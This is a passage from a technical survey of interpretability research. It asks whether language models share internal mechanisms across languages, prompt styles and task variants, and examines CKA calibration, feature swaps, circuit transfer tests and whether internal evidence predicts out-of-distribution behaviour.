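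If researchers train the map to make the combined network perform well, the map can perform part of the computation itself, as with Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites earlier work in which researchers joined distant layers of an image classifier this way and kept high accuracy, though such layers presumably do different things. The paper recommends fitting the map directly to the activations, as Zhou and colleagues did.

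### Swapping features between languages

Bogdanov and Huang (2026) report the most direct test within single models in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the original activation from those few features. Here, each activation had 2,048 to 3,072 coordinates and the dictionary had four times as many features, but at most 128 could be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognizable, such as the end of a sentence.

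Bogdanov and Huang had five models solve the MGSM word problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only the problems that a model solved correctly, with usable written reasoning, in all six languages. Then they selected the range of layers where CKA between languages was highest and trained two autoencoders on each of those layers. They trained one only to reconstruct activations, and the other also to produce similar features for the same problem in any language and different features for different problems.

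To test interchangeability, the researchers took activations from solutions to the same problem in two languages, such as German and English, and found the features active in both. They replaced the German values of those features with the English ones, converted the result back into an activation, and added the part of the German activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. They then ran the model's remaining layers on this new activation. If the features are interchangeable, the model's prediction at the end of its German reasoning should barely change. The researchers measured the change by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions, and divided it by the number of swapped features.

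The extra training objective increased CKA between the languages' features at nearly every layer. It made swaps less disruptive in only 39 of 78:

| Model | Problems kept | Active features shared, ordinary autoencoder | Rise in CKA | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
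| Phi-3-mini | 63 | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

The results differed most between Qwen3-4B and Gemma. At the last layer tested in each model, the share of swaps that changed the most probable next token fell from 35% to 20% in Qwen3-4B but rose from 26% to 45% in Gemma. Llama had the largest rise in CKA but improved in fewer than half of its layers.

The language models were the same, and only the autoencoders differed. The experiment therefore compares two descriptions of each model. It shows that a description can make languages look more alike without its features being easier to swap. It doesn't show that swaps are difficult in models whose own activations have a high CKA.

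A small change in the prediction could also mean that the model never uses the swapped features. Bogdanov and Huang tested for this with two controls at seven layers, for both autoencoders. Swapping in values from a different problem disrupted the prediction more than swapping in values from the same problem in 12 of 14 comparisons, and shuffling the values among the features did so in 13 of 14. So the values usually carry some information about the problem. One of the three exceptions was Gemma with the ordinary autoencoder, where values from a different problem were slightly less disruptive. A control counted as more disruptive if it was worse by any amount, and some differences were small.

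Gemma's very high sharing and its 0 out of 16 may also depend partly on the scale of the activations. The researchers trained the autoencoders on standardized activations but ran the main test on activations at their original scale. When they repeated the test with standardized activations at six layers of the other models, both Qwen results held, but three of the other four verdicts reversed. At the one Gemma layer they tried, the standardized test produced no valid swaps. Qwen also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the strength of the extra objective using a layer of Qwen3-1.7B.

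All five models have four billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to larger ones. Keeping only solved problems makes the languages easier to compare, but it excludes the cases where they are most likely to differ, and it left Llama with about nine test problems. The features that Bogdanov and Huang found most consistently shared had little to do with arithmetic. They responded to the punctuation after an answer, the verb that introduces it ("is", "ist", "es") or the start of a reasoning step. This is partly because the researchers looked for them just before the answer, but even Qwen's results may reflect how a solution is written more than how the model calculates.

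### Three checks on a similarity score

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, proposes that before interpreting any score of this kind, researchers should destroy the correspondence and recompute the score, test the measuring instrument in every condition, and count only independent units.

A study of seventeen languages showed why it matters to test the probes themselves. Rahbar trained a probe in each language to tell grammatical from ungrammatical verb agreement, using the activations of XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, and then applied each probe to the other sixteen languages. Probes transferred worse between languages with more different syntax (the correlation between syntactic distance and accuracy was −0.66), as one would expect if similar languages share more of their representation of grammar.

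But in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probe did no better than guessing even in its own language, so it cannot show whether anything transfers. These are also four of the five languages most distant from the rest. Without them, the correlation weakens to −0.47, and distance explains 22% of the variance instead of 43%. Some of that decline could be due to the smaller range of distances, so Rahbar does not claim that half of the original effect was an artifact. Data from these languages cannot separate the two explanations. A failed probe also does not show that the model lacks the information, which may be at another layer or position. Psychometricians face the same problem when a test is less reliable in some groups than in others.

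Rahbar also used the probes' directions to steer the model toward grammatical sentences. This worked both within and between languages, though the benefit over random directions seemed to shrink as the languages became more distant from each other. If the 272 ordered pairs of languages are treated as independent, the trend has a p-value of 0.0006. But each language appears in 32 pairs, so one unusual language affects many of them. When Rahbar shuffled the labels of the seventeen languages instead of the pairs, the p-value was 0.155. The estimated trend is the same in both analyses, but seventeen languages are too few to distinguish it from chance.

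The same applies to Bogdanov and Huang's layers, which they acknowledge are correlated. Neighboring layers of a model have similar activations, so they are not independent tests. The 25 successes in Qwen come from two related models, and the 16 failures in Gemma come from one. The study is good evidence that a rise in CKA need not make features more interchangeable, because one model is enough to show that, but it is weak evidence about which kinds of model have interchangeable features.

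The remaining check is to destroy the correspondence. Rahbar fine-tuned small Pythia models on 627 sentences while also training their activations to resemble brain scans of people reading those sentences. In the smallest model, CKA with the brain data was 0.34, compared with 0.10 after ordinary fine-tuning. Rahbar then trained other copies with the scans shuffled so that each sentence had the wrong one. Their CKA with the real data was still 0.31, and training on random noise instead of scans also gave 0.31. Only the remaining 0.03 depended on pairing each sentence with its own scan. That difference was statistically significant and somewhat larger in bigger models (0.06 to 0.07), but someone who saw only the rise from 0.10 to 0.34 would have greatly overestimated it.

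This is partly because CKA can be well above zero even for unrelated data. Rahbar had compressed the brain data to 128 dimensions, and the shuffled data had a CKA of 0.204 with the real data before any model was involved. That is almost exactly the number of dimensions divided by the number of sentences (128/627), which is about how much two unrelated 128-dimensional subspaces of a 627-dimensional space overlap. With 256 dimensions, the figure was 0.41.

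Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the same thing happens in comparisons between models. The CKA of unrelated activations rises as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs. For random activations that vary equally in all directions, it is about 0.5 when the two numbers are equal. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the score further, because deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

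They correct the score by shuffling the inputs many times and repeating the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They then find the score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, and rescale the real score so that this threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. With a threshold of 0.2, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5. The rescaled score is better to report than raw CKA, but it still measures only similarity.

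### Shared concept geometry

Some similarities remain after these controls. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It examines how the models arrange about 300 words relative to one another in prompts such as "Thinking of the following concept", and how they arrange different occurrences of the same word in Wikipedia sentences. At matching depths, CKA was above 0.7 for most pairs of models, with a modest drop near the final layers.

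Hu and colleagues used a version of CKA that corrects for small samples, and calibrated their scores with 200 random shuffles, following Gröger and colleagues. Scrambling the prompts while keeping the same words in the same positions lowered the similarity between models considerably, especially in deeper layers. The models' representations also resembled one another much more than they resembled older word representations based on which words occur together. So neither the choice of words nor simple co-occurrence explains most of the similarity.

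They then measured how context changes a word's representation. For about 1,000 words, they subtracted the activation in a neutral prompt from the activation in a prompt about, for example, the word's sensory properties. Different words moved in different directions, but the pattern was similar across models. To test this, they predicted how new words would move in Llama-3.1-8B, using Qwen2.5-7B to find which known words moved most like each new one. They then averaged the known words' movements in Llama, giving more weight to the more similar words. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights, which did no better than chance. The method also worked for a Mistral and a Gemma model.

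Predicting activations for words left out of the fit is stronger evidence than a high CKA, because the shared structure has to hold for new words. But Hu and colleagues did not insert the predicted activations into the second model, so they did not test whether it could use them. The prompts were all in English, and the study compares models rather than languages within a model. Their significance tests treat pairs that share a model as independent observations, and some of the models are closely related, including three Mistral models that the developer made by shrinking a larger one. Both problems make the reported p-values too small, but the similarity is large enough that they probably don't threaten the main finding.

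Researchers disagree about what different models' representations have in common. A popular idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that more capable models converge on the same representation of the world, even if one learns from images and another from text. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. When they instead counted how many of an input's nearest neighbors the two models share, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

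In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA measures relations among all inputs and also depends on exact distances. They connected all the inputs by the shortest possible network of links and counted how many links two models shared, ignoring the links' lengths. This agreement also increased with capability, so the convergence extends beyond close neighbors. The agreement weakened when they required the lengths to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that two models can rank all distances in the same order and still fail a test based on CKA.

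This disagreement matters for swaps because a model's later layers use the activations themselves, not a list of neighbors. Exactly the same concepts could be close together in two conditions while the activations differ too much for the later layers to use one in place of the other. A fitted map may correct the difference, as it did for Zhou and colleagues.

### How to settle the question

Nobody has yet measured, in enough independent models, whether conditions with a higher CKA are also easier to swap. Researchers could do this with a few dozen models from different developers, including some much larger than Bogdanov and Huang's. They would compute calibrated CKA between languages on the original activations at several layers of each model, then run swaps at the same layers.

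Each swap should use two different problems. If the English problem has the answer 29 and the German one has the answer 16, moving the right part of the English activations into the German run should make the model answer 29. Swapping features that the model does not use would not change its answer. The researchers would need to swap in both directions, include problems that the model gets wrong in one language, and fit any maps on other problems. They should report results with and without a map, because a swap that works without a map is evidence that the two languages share their directions as well as their arrangement. If swaps succeeded more often where CKA was higher, and this held when each model family counted once, CKA would be a reasonable way to decide where to look for a shared mechanism.

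A correlation could still arise because better models have both more similar representations and more robust mechanisms. To rule this out, researchers could train some copies of a model to have a higher CKA between translated sentences, and train other copies with the same objective on mismatched sentences, much as Rahbar did with brain scans. If swaps then worked better in the first group, greater similarity would itself make representations more interchangeable. If CKA rose in that group but swaps did not improve, researchers would have little reason to treat a high score as evidence of a shared mechanism.

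## Whether mechanisms carry over between versions of a task

In English, "The man near the cabinet" should continue with "is", and "The men near the cabinet" should continue with "are". Italian has the same rule, with "è" and "sono". A multilingual model that follows the rule in both languages may use one mechanism for both or a separate one for each. Researchers can test this by learning an intervention in one language and applying it in the other. They can do the same with other versions of a task, such as a question with different wording or a longer list.

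### One rule of grammar in many languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, ran this test on four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They studied fifteen languages and three constructions. The first two were agreement between subject and verb, as with "man" and "is", and the gender of pronouns, as in "James lied because he". The third was a missing object, as in "I know what she saw", which can end there, whereas "I know that she saw" needs an object. Not every language has every construction, so each comparison used 7 to 13 languages.

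For each language, they used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in the activations. Swapping the component along the English direction between "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet" should make the model switch from "is" to "are". They then used the English direction to swap components between two Italian sentences. Because both sentences are Italian, this swap tests whether the languages share a direction but doesn't test whether they share an offset.

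The directions carried over between languages in all four models and for all three constructions. Swaps along another language's direction moved the odds toward the predicted word more than the controls did. One control used unrelated words such as "dog" and "run" as the possible continuations, and the other applied the direction to a different construction. Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar syntax at every sentence position the researchers tested. However, the score increases with any shift in the odds, so it does not measure how often a model would have changed its answer.

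The directions may have transferred between languages only because the sentences were close translations of one another. A direction might distinguish "man" from "men" and their translations without representing grammatical number. Boguraev and colleagues' stronger reply is that the directions also worked with continuations that had not appeared in training, although they could not test this for pronouns. They also reply that mere translations would not transfer better between languages with similar syntax. This reply is weak, because they found that such languages also share more related words and more tokens, which could make translations transfer better too.

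In the one model with public training data, if a language's directions worked well in other languages, directions from other languages also tended to work well in it (the correlations were between 0.44 and 0.89). The languages that transferred well were usually those most similar to the others. The amount of training text in a language mattered little for two constructions, but for pronoun gender it correlated at 0.72 with how well directions transferred to and from that language. These correlations are only suggestive because there were so few languages.

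The experiment is good evidence that a model represents number in a similar way in different languages and uses that representation to choose the verb. It does not identify the whole mechanism, because a model could share the representation of number and still find the subject by a separate process in each language. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a dual form for two things as well as a singular and a plural. An English direction might work less well in Arabic, and the method would not show why.

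### Instructions and examples

A prompt can specify a task with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Yang and colleagues found an attention head whose output decodes to "cities" in one task and "companies" in another. They call heads of this kind lexical task heads and looked for them in 17 simple tasks, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared with both prompting styles.

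The definition was lenient, since a head counted if at least one of its top ten decoded words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts. But the researchers also checked whether the heads had the same effect, by averaging their activations over prompts of one style, scaling them up, and inserting them into prompts such as "Japan:", which do not specify a task. Accuracy rose by about the same amount whether the activations came from instructions or from examples. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect.

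Shared heads can also explain why one wording works better than another. The heads were more active in prompts that the model answered correctly, and amplifying the heads corrected some of its wrong answers. A misleading example could activate the heads for another task. When the examples included "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model tended to name a product's country instead of its producer.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the same two prompting styles and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied function vectors, activation patterns that make a model perform a task when added to a prompt that does not specify one. Instructions and examples produced function vectors from different, partly overlapping sets of attention heads. Combining the two kinds of vector also improved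 performance more than using one alone, which suggests that they contribute different things.

The two studies probably disagree because they selected heads differently. Both examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a difference between models does not explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues selected heads whose output describes the task in words, and "cities" describes the task equally well in either style. Researchers select function-vector heads by their effect on the answers, and that effect may depend on the format. Opiełka and colleagues found a similar split between format-independent heads and causally important ones. The lexical task heads do affect the answers, but they account for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. The two prompting styles therefore seem to share part of a mechanism, and how much they share varies by task.

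### Circuits for variants of one task

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested whole circuits instead of single directions or selected heads. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks:

- **Names:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Variants add a third person, change the word order or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".
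- **Boxes:** a prompt says which object is in which box and asks about one of them. Variants change the number of boxes, their labels or the position of the right one in the list.
- **Addition:** variants use two or three numbers, or ask the question in words.
- **Sequences:** the model continues a repeated list, and variants differ in how much of the list it has to match.

For each variant, they found a circuit made up of the 5% of connections that seemed most important. They then measured its faithfulness on another variant of the same task. A transfer failed if the circuit did worse there than the circuit found on that variant, by more than the random variation to be expected with 200 test questions. Across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared 136 pairs:

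| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals suggest that mechanisms usually do not carry over completely, but 101 of the 136 pairs come from the box task. In the other three tasks combined, 15 pairs transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way. The pairs are also not independent, because each variant appears in several.

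A transfer can also fail by a very small margin. Llama's addition circuits all had a faithfulness of at least 0.90 on every variant tested. Two of the five pairs still count as one-way because the results on arithmetic varied so little that even a tiny shortfall exceeded the threshold. The same thing happens in significance tests of invariance with large samples. For most purposes, these results show that Llama's addition mechanism carries over from "10 + 50 =" to "What is the addition of 20 and 40?"

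The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. In GPT-2, the circuit for ordinary names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y", compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on those sentences. In the other direction, the scores were 0.60 and 0.73. Some of the seven pairs are less convincing because the gaps are small. Qwen's circuit for the eighth box in a list scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit. If a failure required a gap of at least 0.10 in each direction, four of the seven pairs would remain.

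Counting shared connections would have been a poor substitute for these tests. The typical overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58, so an overlap of about one half does little to show whether the mechanisms differ.

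### What one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues give two possible explanations for one-way transfer. The mechanism for one variant may include everything needed for the other, or the two variants may have different mechanisms that partly overlap.

The box task shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. The prompts list eight objects, such as "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H", and then ask what one box contains. In Qwen, the circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. But the eighth box's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first, more than the 0.80 of the first box's own circuit. (Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does.)

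A successful transfer shows that a circuit can handle a variant of the task, but the model may normally use a different mechanism there. Suppose that Qwen finds the first object with a shortcut that works only at the start of a list, and finds all others by matching the letter on the box. The matching circuit could also find the first object, so it would transfer to that position even though the model normally uses the shortcut there. The shortcut would not transfer to the other positions.

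A third explanation is that the search found a better circuit for one variant than for the other. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of three objects had a faithfulness of only 0.41 on its own questions. The circuits for the six other list lengths scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on the three-object questions, so all of them transferred to lists of three. The three-object circuit did worse on each of the other lengths than that length's own circuit, so all six pairs count as one-way transfer. A poor circuit for lists of three would be enough to produce this result. It would be fairer to enlarge each circuit until it reaches the same faithfulness on its own variant before comparing transfer.

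The direction of transfer matters for generalization claims. If a circuit found on short lists also works on long ones, this is some evidence that the mechanism extends beyond the easy cases. If only the circuit found on long lists works on both, the mechanism for short lists may still be a shortcut.

### One circuit from two tasks

A researcher might try to avoid comparing pairs by putting all the variants into one dataset and looking for a single circuit that is faithful to everything. Rai and colleagues show why this does not work. They mixed questions from two different tasks in equal numbers and searched for one circuit. In Llama, the results for addition and boxes were as follows:

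| Questions used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit does not work for the other task, but the mixed circuit works for both. The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two: 28% of its connections appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. Such a combination fits easily because the circuit contains 5% of Llama's roughly one million connections.

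This does not happen with every method. The researchers had estimated each connection's importance with EAP-IG, which averages several gradient measurements. When they used EAP, a cruder method that takes only one, the mixed circuit for addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on boxes. Most other pairs of tasks gave the same result with both methods. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful on a mixed dataset whether the model uses one mechanism or several, and this applies both to mixtures of different tasks and to mixtures of variants of one task.

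The same problem affects some evidence for sharing. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favor words that have already appeared in its prompt. Interventions transferred better between more closely related kinds of prompt. A circuit found on a balanced mixture of all kinds recovered more of the effect on average (1.464) than circuits found within one family (1.306). The paper interprets these results as evidence of a common core with variations around it. That may be right, but the comparison of averages cannot establish it, because a circuit found on a mixture can also do well by combining separate mechanisms.

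Rai and colleagues propose grouping the questions before looking for circuits. They record which connections matter for each question and use a clustering algorithm to group questions with similar patterns. This separated the different tasks completely and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed both ways. For the other pairs, the circuits from these groups did not differ more consistently than circuits from random groups. The method can suggest where to look for separate mechanisms, but confirming that they exist still requires an intervention.

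### Attention heads or single neurons

Researchers can build a circuit from large components, such as attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, or from individual neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built both kinds for six tasks, including addition, logic, the names task and science questions, in five models with up to four billion parameters.

For each question, they selected the 10% of components or neurons that seemed most important. A task's circuit consisted of those selected for at least half of its questions. They measured consistency as the share of a single question's selection that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they disabled the circuit and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on that task. They then subtracted the average loss on the same task when they disabled the other tasks' circuits instead.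 A gap of zero means a task's own circuit matters no more to it than other tasks' circuits do on average.

| Unit | Discovery method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Looking only at heads and blocks, or only at neurons, would give a misleading answer to whether a mechanism carries over. A model appears to use the same heads and blocks for every question in a task, but it also appears to use nearly the same ones for unrelated tasks. The mechanism is specific to each task when we look at neurons, but it changes a lot from one question to the next.

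Overlap between circuits is not very informative when the shared components are large, because large components do so many things. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were blocks of thousands of neurons each. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani point out that such reuse could still be a good sign, since a model with general-purpose operations could apply them in new contexts.

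Low consistency among neurons doesn't show that a model uses a new algorithm for each question, either. Many of the neurons in Llama's arithmetic respond only to certain numbers or results, so different sums should involve different neurons even if the procedure is the same. Each question's selection also contained more than 22,000 neurons. An adder like the one Feucht and colleagues found, with 28 neurons shared by sums, months and hours, would make up only about 0.1% of that. A consistency of 4% is therefore compatible with a small shared mechanism.

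Addition was an exception at the level of large components. When Li and Subramani disabled the components in the addition circuit but not in the other task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, disabling such components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

### The discovery method

The circuit that researchers find depends on the method they use. EAP-IG and RelP both estimate the importance of components from gradients, but they calculate the gradients differently. When both methods were applied to the same task, their circuits of heads and blocks had an average overlap of only 0.23, less than the average overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

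Even a single method can find very different circuits for the same task if researchers set it up to do so. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search in GPT-2 that penalizes any connection found in an earlier circuit. The search produced two circuits for the names task, each with 100% accuracy and more than 1,100 connections, that shared only 96 connections.

Whether a circuit seems to transfer also depends on how researchers evaluate it. Some keep only the connections that the search selected, while others keep every outgoing connection of a selected component. Makou and colleagues found that the second method raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Because it restores more of the model, a circuit will often seem to transfer to another condition when the selected connections alone would not.

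Transfer tests can still detect separate mechanisms. In the study of common and rare tokens, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Disabling components confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit tests correctly found separate mechanisms. This makes it more believable that the tests found no such separation between common and rare tokens because none existed, at least at the level of connections between components.

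### The same heads with different roles

A model may also use the same components differently in two conditions. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three numbered facts about which of the points A, B and C are connected, then asked about one of the facts, for instance whether the connection in fact 1 was present.

Researchers took the average difference between a model's activations when it had to read fact 2 and when it had to read fact 1, and added this difference to the activations in an early layer. The prompt still asked about fact 1, but the model answered as if the prompt had asked about fact 2. This edit and its reverse worked on all 512 prompts in which the two facts required different answers, in both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B. Random edits left the answers unchanged.

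The researchers also tracked two attention heads in later layers. After the edit, the share of each head's response that depended on fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen. The edit changed the activations these heads received, not the heads. Restoring either head's earlier output reversed less than 2% of the edit's effect, so these two heads are only a small part of the mechanism. But most other attention heads in the later layers shifted in the same way.

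A head's effect on later components can also change with the task. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on another more than doubled when the question was whether A connects directly to C instead of whether a path leads from A through B to C, even though the facts were identical. In Gemma, predictions of how one head would respond to a change in another had 54% less error when based on measurements from the current task instead of an average over two tasks. In Qwen, the improvement was only 5%, so a head's role does not always depend this much on the task.

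Mohapatra and Bassett conclude that a component's role depends on the model's internal state, but for the two reading tasks this is compatible with a single mechanism. A procedure for "read the fact with this number" has to respond to fact 1 in one case and fact 2 in the other, just as an adder has to respond to different numbers. The edit might only have changed the number the procedure received. In that case, we would count two mechanisms if we described each as reading a particular fact, but one if we described it as reading whichever fact the instruction specifies. The second description is more useful for a generalization claim because it leads to a prediction about fact 3.

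### What would settle the question

Part of this disagreement would disappear if researchers specified a component's causal role before looking for it. For the boxes, one hypothesis is that the model determines the position of the right box and then copies the object at that position. A researcher could test this with two prompts that contain different lists, one asking about the first box and the other about the eighth. If she transplants the representation thought to encode the position from the first prompt into the second, the model should name the first object in the second prompt's list. If it names the first object in the first prompt's list instead, she has moved the answer rather than the position.

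She would repeat this swap both ways for every pair of positions, using directions learned from other lists. If all the swaps worked, the eight positions would be values of a single variable that the model uses in the same way throughout. If swaps worked between the second and seventh positions but failed whenever the first was involved, the model would probably have a separate mechanism for the first position. If none worked, the model might match the letters directly without storing a position, and she would need to test this separately.

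She should then disable the components that carry the position. If the mechanism is shared, accuracy should fall at every position, and by much less on unrelated tasks. Checking unrelated tasks would guard against mistaking general-purpose components for a mechanism specific to the boxes. If accuracy didn't fall, the result would be harder to interpret than if it did, because the model might have a backup for a shared mechanism.

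As with any invariance test, she should set a threshold in advance and first try the procedure on models with known mechanisms. She would also have to repeat the test on each model she wants to make a claim about. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* found that Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B both solve the names task almost perfectly, but the most important attention heads in Pythia attend to the previous token, while those in OLMo suppress the repeated name.

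## Whether internal invariance predicts performance on untested inputs

Suppose a researcher has shown that a model uses the same mechanism to add numbers written as digits and as words. This took her far more work than asking the model a few hundred more questions. For a claim about generalization, the work is worthwhile only if it improves her predictions about inputs she has not tested, such as sums in Roman numerals. Several studies have tried to predict behavior on new kinds of input from evidence inside a network, but they rarely compare their predictions with the best ones that can be made from behavior alone.

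### Counting or nesting brackets

The strings "(())" and "))((" both have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but only the first is properly nested, with an earlier partner for each closing bracket. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to tell valid strings from invalid ones, using no strings like "))((". Every valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every invalid one failed both tests. A model could therefore reach perfect accuracy on the training data by counting brackets or by checking that they nest.

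All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the kinds seen in training. Li and colleagues also gave them 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and the rest fell in between. The models differed in their number of layers and attention heads and in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. But even models with identical settings could differ by more than 90 percentage points in the share of strings they accepted, because of their random starting weights or the order of their training data.

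To predict these differences, Li and colleagues examined the models' attention on familiar strings only. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where the string so far has more closing brackets than opening ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. However, 32% of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

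They also tested how well different kinds of information identify the models that follow the nesting rule, using models left out of the fit. These are the AUROCs:

| Predictor | New models, known training settings | New models, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

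A model's settings predicted its performance on untested inputs better than internal evidence did when the fit included models with similar settings. Without such models in the fit, the settings were almost useless, but the internal evidence still helped.

The study does not compare these predictors with testing the models directly. Someone who suspects that a model only counts brackets can test it on ")(", and a handful of such strings would probably identify the rule better than any attention head. Li and colleagues needed the same suspicion to know which heads to look for. The five general statistics do not refer to nesting, but fitting them required other models' answers to badly nested strings. Internal evidence clearly contained information that accuracy on familiar strings did not, but an evaluator with access to the new strings would not have needed it.

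### Prediction without causation

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that simply moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would produce "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The training examples fit both this rule and the correct one.

In 59 of the models, a head in the first three layers attended strongly to the main auxiliary verb in familiar sentences. The reported precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply that about 45 of these 59 models mostly followed the correct rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The researchers disabled the heads by making their attention uniform or replacing it with its average pattern. This changed the probability of the correct verb by less than one percentage point on average,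 and did not change accuracy on familiar sentences.

The heads therefore predicted which rule a model followed, although the model could follow that rule without them. Training that leads to the correct rule may also tend to produce these heads as a side effect. The models may also have had backups for these heads, so the result does not show that the models never use the heads.

In the bracket models, making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average but had large effects on badly nested ones. Models with one type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule less after the change, while models with another type followed it more, as if those heads had been interfering with the rule. This reversal appeared when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behavior on the new strings. When they instead used behavior on familiar strings, as they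 had for their main predictions, disabling either type tended to make models follow the nesting rule less. A quarter of the heads of the second type behaved differently on familiar and new strings.

A correlation like this is useful only for models similar to those in which researchers found it. Li and colleagues had hundreds of models trained on the same data, but an evaluator usually has a single version of a large language model. She needs another reason to think that an internal pattern matters, which can be evidence that it plays a causal role.

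Even good causal evidence from familiar inputs may not show how a model handles new ones. Eighteen of the one-layer models judged badly nested strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, a researcher could have correctly described how these models handled every familiar string and still mispredicted their answers on new ones.

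### The Circuit Alignment Score

The studies above based their predictions on heads that indicate a particular rule, not on whether a mechanism stays the same across conditions. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether that stability predicts performance, using image classifiers. One of its datasets, PACS, contains seven classes of object, such as dogs and guitars, in four styles: photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A classifier trains on three styles, and the aim is to predict its accuracy on the fourth.

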